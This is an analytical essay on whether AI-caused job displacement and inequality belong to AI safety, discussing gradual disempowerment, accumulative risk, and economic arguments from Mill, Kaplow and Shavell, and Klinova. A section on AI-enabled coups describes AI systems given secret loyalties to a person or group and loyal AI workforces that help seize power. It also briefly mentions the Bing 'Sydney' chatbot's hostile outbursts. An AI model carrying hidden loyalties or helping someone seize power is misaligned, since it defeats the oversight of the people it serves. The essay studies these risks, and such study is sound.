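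Even perfect evidence of this kind would show only that displacement is harmful. To show that it belongs to AI safety, Hazra and colleagues need another premise, and they suggest several. They say the field's mission is to create beneficial AI, which mass displacement would frustrate. But plenty of research on beneficial AI, such as work on better medical diagnosis, isn't safety research. They also say people judge long-term catastrophic risks badly, so the field shouldn't focus only on those risks. That is a reason to work on other problems too, but not a reason to choose job loss in particular. Finally, they cite research on gradual disempowerment to say that replacing workers could weaken people's influence over society, and they say economic damage can build up into a catastrophe, but someone who limits the field to catastrophes could accept both points.

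The Safety Conception would supply the missing premise that AI safety covers every harm from AI. If that premise is true and displacement is a harm from AI, then research on reducing displacement is AI safety. The freelance data support only the claim that displacement is a harm from AI.

### Who writes the agenda

By 2023, companies and governments were setting the scope of AI safety more through their budgets than through definitions. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, pointed out that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from current systems. The UK had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most capable models and was planning an AI safety summit. Lazar and Nelson objected that research priorities were already being set around a technical agenda that could not answer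 the critical questions. They wanted a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people, organisations and incentives around it.

They also wrote that companies and governments use digital technology to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe "means understanding and mitigating risks to those values, too". This idea of safety is wider than the Safety Conception, because someone can violate a right without leaving anyone measurably worse off.

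The charge that a small group set the agenda has some support. Roytburg and Miller say that effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority, has heavily influenced the field's direction. At the Stanford workshop that Valenzuela and Harding describe, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed explained how the community sustains itself through its own forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) predicts that researchers will describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem, even when a safety measure caused it. One could check this prediction against published papers.

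Road safety offers a precedent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) recounts how the motor industry once promoted a version of road safety that covered driver education, traffic enforcement and road engineering but left out the design of cars, the one thing manufacturers controlled. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* attacked that omission. *Unsafe at any AUC* concludes that AI safety should focus on harms happening now, especially to marginalised communities.

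Nader's example is good evidence that companies define "safety" to suit themselves. It gives less support for including job loss in AI safety, because Nader mainly added a new cause of a harm that car safety already covered, deaths and injuries on the roads. Even a boundary drawn by self-interested people could be in the right place, so judging it requires looking at what it excludes.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the Stanford workshop a more formal reason to include other people. He and Simon Zhuang had studied what happens when someone cares about several independent things but can measure only some of them, and so tells a machine to maximise those. Under mild assumptions, the outcome eventually becomes arbitrarily bad by that person's own standards, because the machine keeps sacrificing the unmeasured things for small gains in the measured ones. If each thing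 matters to a different person, the people whose concerns the designers left out end up worse off, rather than merely missing the benefits. For example, a scheduling system scored on sales and wage costs would give up its staff's predictable hours for the smallest improvement in either.

Valenzuela and Harding take this as an argument for bringing underrepresented viewpoints into the AI safety community. Workshop participants questioned how well the result applies to real systems, where the things people care about are rarely independent. It is also hard to extend the result from a machine to a research community, since researchers don't pursue a single score so relentlessly. The result best supports consulting the shop's staff before anyone installs the scheduler, which wouldn't require AI safety researchers to take up unemployment insurance.

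### A field without a method

If AI safety covers every harm from pathogens to job loss, it is hard to say what skills its members need or how reviewers should judge their work. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, give the fullest account of this problem. In industrial safety, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and engineers have established ways to assess that risk. They think "safety" in AI has since spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice, and to milder ones, such as effects on mood. A UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit included disruption to labour markets among the risks of AI. When the summit ended, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas said its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

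Fearnley and Habli don't say whether the spread is good or bad overall, but they warn that treating everything as a safety issue could leave the concept "operationally meaningless". They say separate fields make it easier to fit methods to problems and to decide who is responsible. They also cite research suggesting that developers can use a loose idea of safety to pass off general improvements in their models as progress on safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini made the same accusation against a narrow definition, so a developer could apparently use either to mislead people.

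This history gives little support to people who want a narrow field. Fearnley and Habli count existential risk as one of the additions, because it brought in speculative long-term harms and the loss of human agency. The narrow field also has no single method, since its members write philosophy, run experiments on models and draft treaties. If a field needs a distinctive method, AI safety wasn't a field even before anybody proposed adding job loss. If a shared aim is enough, the lack of a distinctive method doesn't count against the broad field either.

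A broad field might still find a common method in safety engineering. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* notes that engineers have long studied machines together with the people around them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) argues that safety has to be designed into whole systems, not just models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A conceptual model to guide AI risk governance strategies* recommends assessing technology and organisation together, and adds that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that build the models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object only to making engineering methods a requirement for entering the field, so they could accept them as a shared tool.

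One such tool is the safety case, which the British nuclear industry began using more than sixty years ago. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Fearnley and Habli think a broader idea of safety could improve safety cases by making developers say which harms they considered, how far they reduced them and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. The imagined firm could write a safety case before deploying its sales model. It would have to name the loss of a thousand livelihoods as a hazard and say how it would respond, perhaps by giving a year's notice or moving people to other work.

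That would be better than saying nothing. But a safety case covers one system in one setting, while mass job loss would come from thousands of firms, each of which might show that its own cuts were tolerable. Engineers can also draw on decades of practice with reactors and aircraft when they decide what risk is acceptable, whereas firms have no comparable practice for deciding how many job cuts are acceptable.

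## The case for including harms that cost people control

Even if each firm's layoffs were tolerable on their own, together they could leave most people with nothing to offer that a firm or government needs. Holders of the disempowerment view worry that people could then lose control over their society. They can accept that AI safety should cover only irreversible harms, and argue that some economic changes are irreversible.

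*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how people might lose control this way. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. It could happen without a sudden takeover or any AI system rebelling, even if every model did exactly what its owner asked.

### Why institutions serve people

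Someone who buys a coffee depends on farmers, lorry drivers and baristas, most of them strangers. They serve her because she can pay, and she can pay mainly because somebody wants her work. Kulveit and colleagues think much of society works through this kind of dependence. People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. But they think the dependence matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

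Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Institutions broadly give people what they want, partly because they need people's labour, taxes, spending and consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in most of these roles.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, who have less to withhold when they object.
4. People's losses in one institution weaken their hold on the others.
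5. Eventually people can't command enough resources or influence to reverse the process, and perhaps not enough to feed themselves.

The first step is easiest to support in the case of the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century. So the American economy consists largely of people making things for other people.

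Competition drives the second step. A company that has humans check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. And if students expect AI to do accounting soon, fewer will train as accountants, which gives firms another reason to buy the AI.

Wages might not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model, inspired by simulations by economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every task. If that is right, a decade of rising pay would be no evidence of safety. It also wouldn't count against the theory, even though it is one of the most obvious pieces of evidence to cite, so people should want other tests.

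The third step is clearest for governments. They need taxpayers to fund them, soldiers and police to protect them, and officials to carry out their decisions. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states to become more inclusive. A government that needed skilled workers and a willing army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states depend less on their citizens because they live off income such as oil revenue, which lets them do without most people's taxes and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

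Drago and Laine (2025) named *The Intelligence Curse* after the resource curse, the pattern of poor institutions in resource-rich countries that is also a concern in *Alignment Is Not All You Need*. An oil-funded government needs engineers, guards and a port, but gains little revenue from teaching everyone else's children to read. If AI became the main source of output, other governments and large firms would have similarly weak reasons to invest in people. In their introduction to the series, Drago and Laine predict that readers will lose their jobs and, worse, that the economy will stop needing ordinary people at all.

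AI might reduce a government's dependence on its people more than oil does. An oil state still recruits its soldiers and tax inspectors from the population, where they have relatives.

The argument is more speculative for culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs and practices as spreading from person to person, a little like organisms. Beliefs that ruined everyone who held them have tended to die out with their communities. If AI systems could write, spread and act on such a belief, it could survive without healthy human believers. Kulveit and colleagues offer the "Sydney" personality of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot as a small precedent. People wrote about its hostile outbursts, the articles entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models could easily imitate it. The harm was slight, and people did most of the spreading.

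### How one loss leads to another

A natural reply is that institutions check one another. If AI makes workers poor, for example, voters can get the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing companies to fund payments to citizens might make people's loss of control worse. Governments that depend on their citizens' taxes have to keep those citizens productive and cooperative. If citizens instead depend on payments from the government, they lose economic influence over the state, and the state gains economic influence over them. The payments would relieve poverty, but citizens would rely more on the state behaving well just as it had less reason to do so. Companies would also have more money to spend on lobbying against the tax. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence policy and public attitudes, without the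 help of AI.

Countries also compete, so one that limits AI to protect its people's influence may fall behind others that don't. The most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps unless countries coordinate.

They don't put a probability on any of this, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that ends in extinction. That figure is one person's judgment and isn't derived from the five steps.

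Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a more general reason to look beyond sudden disasters. The philosopher Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which smaller harms, usually called ethical or social, build up past critical thresholds. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, as Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic destabilisation and violations of rights slowly converge until society collapses for good.

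The two accounts treat job loss differently. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes economic destabilisation because it makes society fragile. Kulveit and colleagues include job loss because it takes away people's leverage, and in their account there might be no collapse, and GDP could grow the whole time. Fragility is also the looser criterion, since almost any serious harm makes a society somewhat less able to cope with the next one.

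*Labor Participation is an Alignment Risk* also relies on fragility, warning that mass unemployment could disable the government just when it needed to respond to a dangerous AI system. It then compares expected deaths. A 50 per cent chance of 50 million deaths from economic disruption comes to 25 million, the same as a 0.5 per cent chance of 5 billion deaths from an AI catastrophe. The estimate of 50 million deaths draws on research by Harvey Brenner that linked each percentage point of US unemployment to a rise of about 2 per cent in mortality. Applying that ratio from past recessions to years of 20 per cent unemployment is a large extrapolation, because a government could change the ratio with healthcare and income support. If the estimate were right, the death toll alone would make mass unemployment catastrophic, without any argument about control.

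### An income without a say

In a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, as saying that superhuman intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant "the effect on jobs". People on Twitter mocked Blumenthal. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone finds the mockery reasonable but thinks job loss and human extinction might be more closely related than they sound. She argues that if AI did almost all work, people might have too little power to control the resources they need to survive.

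She says this depends on three assumptions, which she calls debatable but not unreasonable. AI would have to do most cognitive tasks better than people, firms would have to automate most valuable work, and people would have to fail to keep high-level control of the AI systems in the economy.

Her most useful point is that giving people without jobs enough money to live on, as a universal basic income is meant to do, is a different problem from giving them power. She thinks few people are working on the second problem. The imagined firm's thousand workers could once have gone on strike. A monthly government payment equal to their old wages would leave them no poorer, but they would have no work to withhold if the government cut it.

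Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even get richer while their share of economic influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people buy 70 of them. Later it produces 1,000 units and people buy 140. People now buy twice as much, but their share has fallen from 70 to 14 per cent, and the rest of the economy builds things for AI systems or their owners. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

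Whether relative disempowerment is a catastrophe depends partly on one's values. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss of potential even if living standards never fell. Someone who cares mainly about welfare might be content with 140 units if they were secure, but people with 14 per cent of the influence would find it harder to protect what they had.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the economic route as a flowchart from capable AI, through widespread use and job displacement, to people who can't afford to survive. It recommends handling much of the risk "downstream", by managing how society takes up AI and making sure people's needs are met. That would deal with absolute disempowerment but, on Whittlestone's account, would leave relative disempowerment in place.

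Her own suggestions look odd as labour policy. For example, she suggests asking whether people should keep certain jobs, such as parts of politics and infrastructure, because of the power that comes with them. She notes that there is little reason to treat some jobs as more important than others if the concern is people who need work. But a few thousand jobs in electricity grids and ministries might matter more for keeping control than a million elsewhere.

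### Orders that nobody can refuse

Power can also become concentrated quickly, without mass unemployment first, if someone sets out to seize it. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson and colleagues (2025) assess the risk that a small group, or even one person, uses advanced AI to take over a state. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are the most likely to do this, and that it could happen in established democracies.

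At present even dictators depend on soldiers to fight and civil servants to run the government, and any of them might refuse, stall or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 20 officials, each with a 90 per cent chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If AI does the work of 18 of them, the chance that the remaining two comply is 81 per cent. Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so the true figures would differ, but replacing officials with AI would still leave fewer people who could stop the plot.

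Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI raises the risk:

- Leaders could have an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that others then use and trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human expert at planning, designing weapons or breaking into computer systems.

Concentration of military and political power fits into AI safety more easily than gradual disempowerment does, because someone intends the harm and much of the danger lies in particular models. AI safety researchers already look for hidden goals in models, and looking for hidden loyalties is similar work. This harm could involve very few jobs, since a country might automate its army while unemployment stayed at 4 per cent.

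The two routes still share a mechanism. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government has to avoid antagonising its soldiers, or the population they come from, too much, and that soldiers can disobey. An automated force would remove both limits, and good enough surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it started. A government might acquire these tools for ordinary reasons, such as cutting costs or keeping up with a rival, and leave them to whoever takes office next.

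### How Amodei sorts the risks

Dario Amodei, the first-named author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", now runs the AI company Anthropic. Economic consequences were a side topic in that paper, but Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), gives them one of five main sections. He asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and lists what a national security adviser should fear from it:

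1. The country has dangerous goals of its own.
2. Terrorists or others use it to cause destruction.
3. A dictator, or a company, uses it to seize power.
4. It takes part peacefully in the economy but causes mass unemployment or radically concentrates wealth.
5. It changes the world so fast that the indirect effects are destabilising.

He classes the first three as security risks, then sets them aside and turns to the economy. So the essay is good evidence that he considers job loss a grave risk from AI, but weaker evidence that he would call it a safety problem.

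In the economic section, he separates job displacement from what he calls economic concentration of power. He repeats his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also worries that a very small, very rich group could effectively control government policy while ordinary citizens have no economic leverage. He writes that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the population as a whole. He describes this loss of leverage as another kind of disempowerment, alongside disempowerment by AI itself and by governments that use force. His argument is very close to Kulveit and colleagues', except that in his version the power goes to other people.

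Amodei uses two fortunes to show how concentrated wealth already is. John D. Rockefeller's was about 2 per cent of US GDP in his day, equivalent to about $600 billion now, while Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. Great wealth doesn't automatically bring control of policy, but Amodei thinks the financial interests of large technology companies and the political interests of the US government are already too closely tied. As the head of an AI company, he has an obvious stake in the subject, but he includes AI companies among the actors who might seize power and admits that this is awkward for him to say.

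Amodei's remedies include better data on displacement, progressive taxation and philanthropy. He expects taxation and philanthropy to help with both economic problems. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend taxing AI revenue. But the worry about citizens who live off state payments applies equally to Amodei's plan, and he presents the measures against displacement as ways to buy time.

### Whether votes, property and law would hold

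The weakest part of the disempowerment view is the inference that institutions that don't need people's work will stop serving them. Pensioners are a counterexample. Most do no paid work and many live largely on state payments, yet politicians in rich democracies court them more eagerly than almost anyone else because they vote.

A defender can reply that pensioners live in a society that still runs on work. The government needs working people, who love their parents and expect to retire one day. Nobody has seen whether votes would keep their force if they were most citizens' only source of power. Kulveit and colleagues think elections might continue but matter less and less as politicians came to rely on AI systems to advise them, draft laws and explain existing ones. This is a plausible way for votes to lose their force, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show that it would happen.

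Jedlička thinks the scenarios in Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. leave out resistance. In his view, they model only the feedback that makes the risks worse, so they describe a society that slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Long before AI can replace them, people who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise, strike or elect someone who promises to stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues explain why economic, political and cultural pressures might together defeat opposition. They don't say under what conditions opposition would succeed, and their account needs that. Success probably depends mainly on timing. Workers have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still need them, so a slow transition gives them years to win protections that would outlast their jobs. They have much less time if the transition is fast, or if wages rise until shortly before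 they collapse.

Property might protect people too. If everyone owned shares in AI companies, they would have an income that the government couldn't cut from its budget. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that ownership isn't enough to keep power when technology changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy was very powerful at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But most of the aristocrats who lost power stayed rich, so their case is a better precedent for relative than for absolute disempowerment. A more basic problem is that property rights depend on someone enforcing them. Governments have seized property before, and they would find it easier if the owners had no other leverage.

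A constitution can entrench a right to vote or to an income, which makes gradual erosion of that right slower and more visible. But like any law, it works only if judges, police and soldiers act on it, and those are among the jobs that AI might take over.

Another reply is that AI could defend people. If everyone had a loyal and capable AI representative, it could read the thousand-page bill, spot the clause that hurts its user and negotiate as fast as any company's system. Kulveit and colleagues include such delegates among their own proposals. But even an excellent representative can't do much for someone who has nothing to offer and no enforceable rights. It also matters whose AI is the most capable, because an aligned model may serve a company rather than the people it affects, as the model that replaced the imagined firm's workers did.

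Resource-rich democracies are serious evidence against this view. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is one. Botswana has relied heavily on diamonds and held regular elections since independence. So a country can remain democratic with a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' labour, and institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it. This should somewhat reassure people in established democracies, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Norway also needs its nurses, soldiers and taxpayers. No country has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people at once. Drago and Laine seem to share some of this hope in institutions, since their plan includes making them more democratic as AI grows more powerful.

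All of this assumes that AI can replace people almost completely. A reader of Whittlestone's post doubted it, because new technology keeps creating mental work that nobody had imagined, such as computer programming. Amodei answers that displaced farmers could move to factories because farm machinery couldn't do factory work, but an AI with the full range of human mental abilities would also be good at the new jobs. If he is wrong and people keep even a fifth of the essential work, they could halt the economy by refusing to do it, and most of the argument for gradual disempowerment would fail.

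### Which job losses stay outside

Taken literally, the disempowerment view excludes most of the job losses that people now argue about. It excludes the thousand layoffs at the imagined firm, even if the workers never find other jobs, because a thousand people can be badly harmed without the public losing any control over the firm or the government. It excludes the fall in freelance writing work after ChatGPT appeared for the same reason. It would exclude even a slump with 15 per cent unemployment, as long as voters could remove the government and its successor could change course.

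Some much smaller job losses would also count as AI safety problems because they cost people control. If an army replaced 5,000 soldiers with drones under one person's command, this would barely affect the labour market but might greatly change who could stop a coup.

The hard cases are harms that matter only in total. Automating a single office doesn't take away people's leverage. Researchers could still study the total effect, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP (counted separately from labour and capital), the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how far laws have become too complex for people to follow. They list as open questions where the tipping points are and how to tell useful assistance from a harmful loss of influence. Until someone answers those questions, the view gives no threshold for how much job loss is too much, and anyone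 who wants a particular layoff to count as a safety problem can call it a step towards people losing control.

The disempowerment view does at least change what a researcher would look for. Someone who studies job loss as a hardship wants to know whether the displaced workers have found new work and what it pays. Someone who studies it as disempowerment would ask whether those workers could still make a government or an employer listen, which a rise in their incomes wouldn't show.

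## The case for leaving jobs and inequality to general institutions

The imagined firm's thousand former workers need an income whether or not anyone calls their loss a safety problem. People who hold the general-institutions view would give them the same help as anyone else who is out of work, since they have the same bills to pay as people who lost their jobs in a recession. A benefit reserved for people displaced by AI would also require officials to decide who qualified, and it is often hard to tell whether AI or a recession caused a job loss.

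The view relies on the moral claim that nobody has a right to be spared fair competition, and the economic claim that governments can help the losers more cheaply through taxes than by restricting what they lost to. Both claims hold only under certain conditions, which AI may not meet.

### Losing to a rival

John Stuart Mill made the moral claim in *On Liberty* (1859). He wrote that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive exam benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thought society could justifiably interfere with someone's conduct only if it damaged others' interests, but that such damage did not always justify interference. In his view, disappointed competitors have no legal or moral right to be spared this kind of loss, and society should step in only when the winner used "fraud or treachery, and force".

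Courts draw a similar line in tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them. A baker generally can't sue a rival for selling better bread, even if he drives her out of business. She can sue if he smashes her oven or lies to customers about her flour. She might lose the same amount of money each time, but courts consider how he caused the loss. Workers who lose their jobs may be able to claim notice or redundancy pay, but under contracts and employment law rather than tort law.

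By this standard, the imagined firm did not wrong its workers by buying the model, so long as it paid what it owed them. A novelist whose books a developer copied without permission has a different complaint, so it helps to separate Hazra and colleagues' point about copyright from their point about automation.

Mill defended competition because he thought people in general are better off if nobody has to hold back for fear of disappointing a competitor, not because he thought winners had a right to win. In the same chapter he calls trade "a social act", which society may in principle regulate, and says that restrictions on it are wrong only because they fail to produce the results people want. So if someone could show that limiting an AI product would work better than allowing it, Mill's principle of liberty would give no reason to object.

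In *The Principles of Political Economy*, Mill argued that machinery benefits workers as a class in the long run, but that governments must still relieve the harm it does to people alive now. He thought legislators had no more legitimate concern than workers "sacrificed to the gains of their fellow-citizens and of posterity". He added that legislators would have to slow the spread of machinery if it ever happened so fast that it seriously reduced the funds for employing people, but he thought this unlikely because improvements arrived gradually. His theory of how capital supports wages is out of date, but speed still matters, and anyone who cites Mill in favour of leaving AI alone has to assume that AI will arrive gradually too.

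### Price changes and pollution

Economists have their own reason for treating competition differently from injury. They distinguish direct damage to other people from effects that work through prices.

Suppose a factory saves £100 by dumping waste in a river, and the fishermen downstream lose £400 worth of fish. Nobody else gets the fish, so society is £300 worse off. Now suppose a designer charges £500 for a logo until an AI service offers equally good ones for £100. If she matches the price, she loses £400 on each logo, but each customer saves £400. People who couldn't afford a logo before can now buy one, which is a further gain. Banning the service would protect her income only by taking the same amount from her customers, and the people who could afford only the cheaper logos would go without.

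In a market that otherwise works well, pollution makes the total smaller, while a fall in price mainly moves money from one person to another. Taxing the pollution therefore corrects a waste, but whether the designer should get some of her £400 back is a question about distribution.

In *AI and Shared Prosperity*, Klinova and Korinek (2021) compare technology that displaces workers with carbon emissions. They argue that the company introducing it doesn't pay for the disrupted livelihoods, the distressed families and communities, or the "deaths of despair" that can follow, so market prices encourage it to automate too much.

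Some of the harm from job loss has no matching gain elsewhere. When a designer loses a fee to AI, her customer saves that money, but if she becomes depressed, nobody benefits from that. Long unemployment can cause depression whatever led to it, and a town that loses its car plant to a foreign competitor suffers in the same way. This harm is therefore a good reason to charge employers for mass layoffs in general, but a weaker reason for a policy on AI alone.

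### One tool for each goal

Under the Tinbergen rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, a government with several independent goals generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments, just as solving for two unknowns takes two separate equations.

Suppose a government wants AI to make services cheaper for households and also wants displaced workers to keep their incomes. If it can only limit the use of AI, every job it saves reduces the benefit to households. If it can also pay the workers, it can allow the technology and decide on the payments separately.

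Tinbergen's rule gives the number of instruments needed but doesn't match them to goals. To match them, economists often add the Targeting Principle, that a policy should act as directly as possible on the problem. The direct remedy for a low income is money, and for a model that explains how to make a pathogen it is a restriction on the model. This is probably the neatest argument for giving the two problems to different bodies.

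But one ministry can operate several instruments, so the rule doesn't require separate institutions. An instrument also counts only if the government can use it. If the legislature will never vote for the payments, the government in this example has only one instrument.

### Why economists prefer taxes

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, argued that redistributing through the income tax is almost always more efficient than redistributing through legal rules, even though taxes discourage work. By "legal rules" they meant all rules outside the tax and welfare system, such as a rule making rich people pay higher damages in court.

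Suppose high earners pay 30 per cent of their income in tax, and an inefficient legal rule moves another 1 per cent from them to the poor. They give up 31 cents of each extra dollar. If the government dropped the rule and raised the tax to 31 per cent, high earners would have the same reason to work, and the poor could receive the same amount without the waste the rule caused. Redistribution discourages work by the same amount whether a government uses taxes or legal rules.

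In Kaplow and Shavell's longer example, everyone expects $1,000 in accident costs under an efficient rule. A second rule ties damages to income, which makes the poorest people $500 better off and makes someone who earns $100,000 worse off by $1,000. But the rich then take too many precautions and the poor too few, which wastes an average of $250 per person. Kaplow and Shavell return to the efficient rule and, at each income level, raise or lower the tax by the amount the second rule had taken or given. Nobody pays more overall than under the second rule, and nobody's reward for an extra hour of work changes. The government collects $8,250 per person instead of $8,000, and it can share out the extra $250 so that everyone is better off.

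A law that made the imagined firm keep staff whom a model could replace would be like the second rule. It would move money to the workers but waste whatever the model could have saved. Kaplow and Shavell rank an excise tax (a tax on a particular product) between such a rule and an income tax. In their example, a tax on yachts wastes less than making yacht owners take excessive precautions, but unlike an income tax it also discourages sailing. A tax on AI software would fall in the same middle position.

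They add that people who contract with each other adjust their prices to legal rules, so an employer who must promise generous severance may offer lower wages. They also argue that legal rules tend to help only the few people who end up in a dispute. A ban on replacing staff, for example, would not help graduates whom firms never hired, and much of the displacement so far seems to have come from reduced hiring.

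The argument has several assumptions that matter for AI:

- The government really does change the tax. Kaplow and Shavell mention the objection that legislatures redistribute too little, but they decline to settle what courts should do about it. A legislature that won't raise taxes might still restrict automation, since the cost of a restriction doesn't appear in the budget.
- Only income matters. An income tax treats a designer whose pay has fallen from $60,000 to $30,000 just like a nurse who has always earned $30,000. Kaplow and Shavell admit that in practice a few people might lose from the switch.
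- Nobody deserves payment because of what someone did to them. They set such claims aside explicitly, so their argument can't refute someone who thinks the firm owes its workers something.
- Each person's ability to earn is fixed. In their proof, income depends only on ability and effort, whereas automation changes what a given ability is worth.

### Whether anyone pays the workers

A hypothetical example shows how much this case depends on the first of these assumptions. Suppose an AI system would gain other people 100 and cost some workers 40. Because taxes discourage work and cost money to collect, each unit paid to the workers costs everyone else 1.25, so compensating the workers fully costs 50.

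| | Other people | Workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block the technology | 0 | 0 |
| Allow it and compensate workers fully | +50 | 0 |
| Allow it and compensate them for half | +75 | −20 |
| Allow it and pay nothing | +100 | −40 |

Allowing the technology and compensating the workers is clearly better than blocking it, since the workers are no worse off and everyone else gains 50. The case for general institutions is strongest here, and it would hold even if compensation cost much more, because the payments would have to cost 2.5 per unit to use up the whole gain.

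If nobody compensates the workers, the total still rises by 60, but the result is worse than blocking the technology if a unit lost by a worker counts for more than 2.5 times a unit gained by someone else. That weight isn't extreme, since people often assume that an extra pound is worth twice as much to someone with half the income. On that assumption, if the workers had a quarter of the winners' incomes, their loss of 40 would count as 160 against a gain of 100.

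Economists often call a change efficient if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Someone who says "tax and transfer will handle it" is also making a political prediction that the compensation will be paid. With a weight of four, the technology is worth 50 with full compensation and minus 60 without any. A government that had to decide before it knew whether the payments would pass should allow the technology only if it thought they had at least about a 55 per cent chance.

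The size of the gain also matters. If the technology brought others only 45, they couldn't afford the 50 that full compensation costs, and blocking the technology would be better than allowing it and paying. The same would be true if lost status and purpose raised the sum workers needed from 40 to more than 80, assuming money could make up for such losses at all.

### Changing the technology instead

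Klinova, in *Governing AI to Advance Shared Prosperity*, doubts that those who gain from AI will compensate those who lose. She points out that no system exists for taxing AI's gains and redistributing them across the world, and she thinks that politicians, if they ever create one, will very likely move more slowly than the technology. For example, according to Klinova and Korinek, customer service chatbots displace workers in the United States, India and the Philippines, while the new jobs go mostly to graduates and are probably fewer and in other places. The US government could tax an American chatbot company, but American voters might not want to send the money to displaced workers in the Philippines.

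Klinova therefore favours steering, or influencing what kinds of AI people build so that it raises demand for workers. She cites the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz among those who want AI that complements workers. She also draws on Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who study the direction of technological change. They argue that automation takes tasks away from workers while other innovations create new tasks for them. In the United States, they find, these two effects roughly balanced in the four decades after the Second World War, but automation outpaced the creation of new tasks over the next three.

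Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn about "so-so" technologies, which displace workers without making production much cheaper. Like the technology that brought a gain of only 45, they produce too little to share. The economic case for steering is strongest for these technologies, since society gives up little by not building them.

Taxes can make so-so technologies profitable. Suppose a worker takes home $80, and taxes on her work bring her employer's cost to $100. A lightly taxed machine does the same job for $90. The firm saves $10 by buying it, even though the worker was cheaper before tax, and the government loses $20 in revenue. Klinova argues that low interest rates and restrictions on immigration also encourage firms to automate. But a finance ministry could correct the tax bias without knowing anything about AI, so this part of the case for steering also supports using general institutions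 better.

Klinova and Korinek would also put duties on developers. If displacing workers is seen as "fair game", they argue, workers have to retrain and taxpayers have to fund the safety net, but if it is seen as an ethical wrong, the AI industry should avoid causing it on a large scale. They think developers have a responsibility to consider the costs of displacement until governments make companies bear them, just as polluters should cut their emissions even where there is no carbon tax.

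To help, they give developers questions to ask about a product: which workers it displaces, where and for whom it creates jobs, whether lower prices will increase sales, and what will happen to suppliers, competitors and wages. The answers can differ a lot between products. Driverless vans would replace grocery delivery drivers, but households that now do their own shopping might start ordering deliveries, and some of the drivers could pack those orders. They expect chatbots, by contrast, to destroy more jobs than they create for the kind of worker displaced.

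AI that "augments" workers can eliminate jobs too. If it lets each person produce 10 per cent more, the firm needs roughly a tenth fewer people for the same output. It will keep them all only if it cuts prices and customers buy enough extra. Klinova says that companies can freely call their products augmenting, so she wants them to publish the products' effects on labour demand and independent surveys of the workers who use them.

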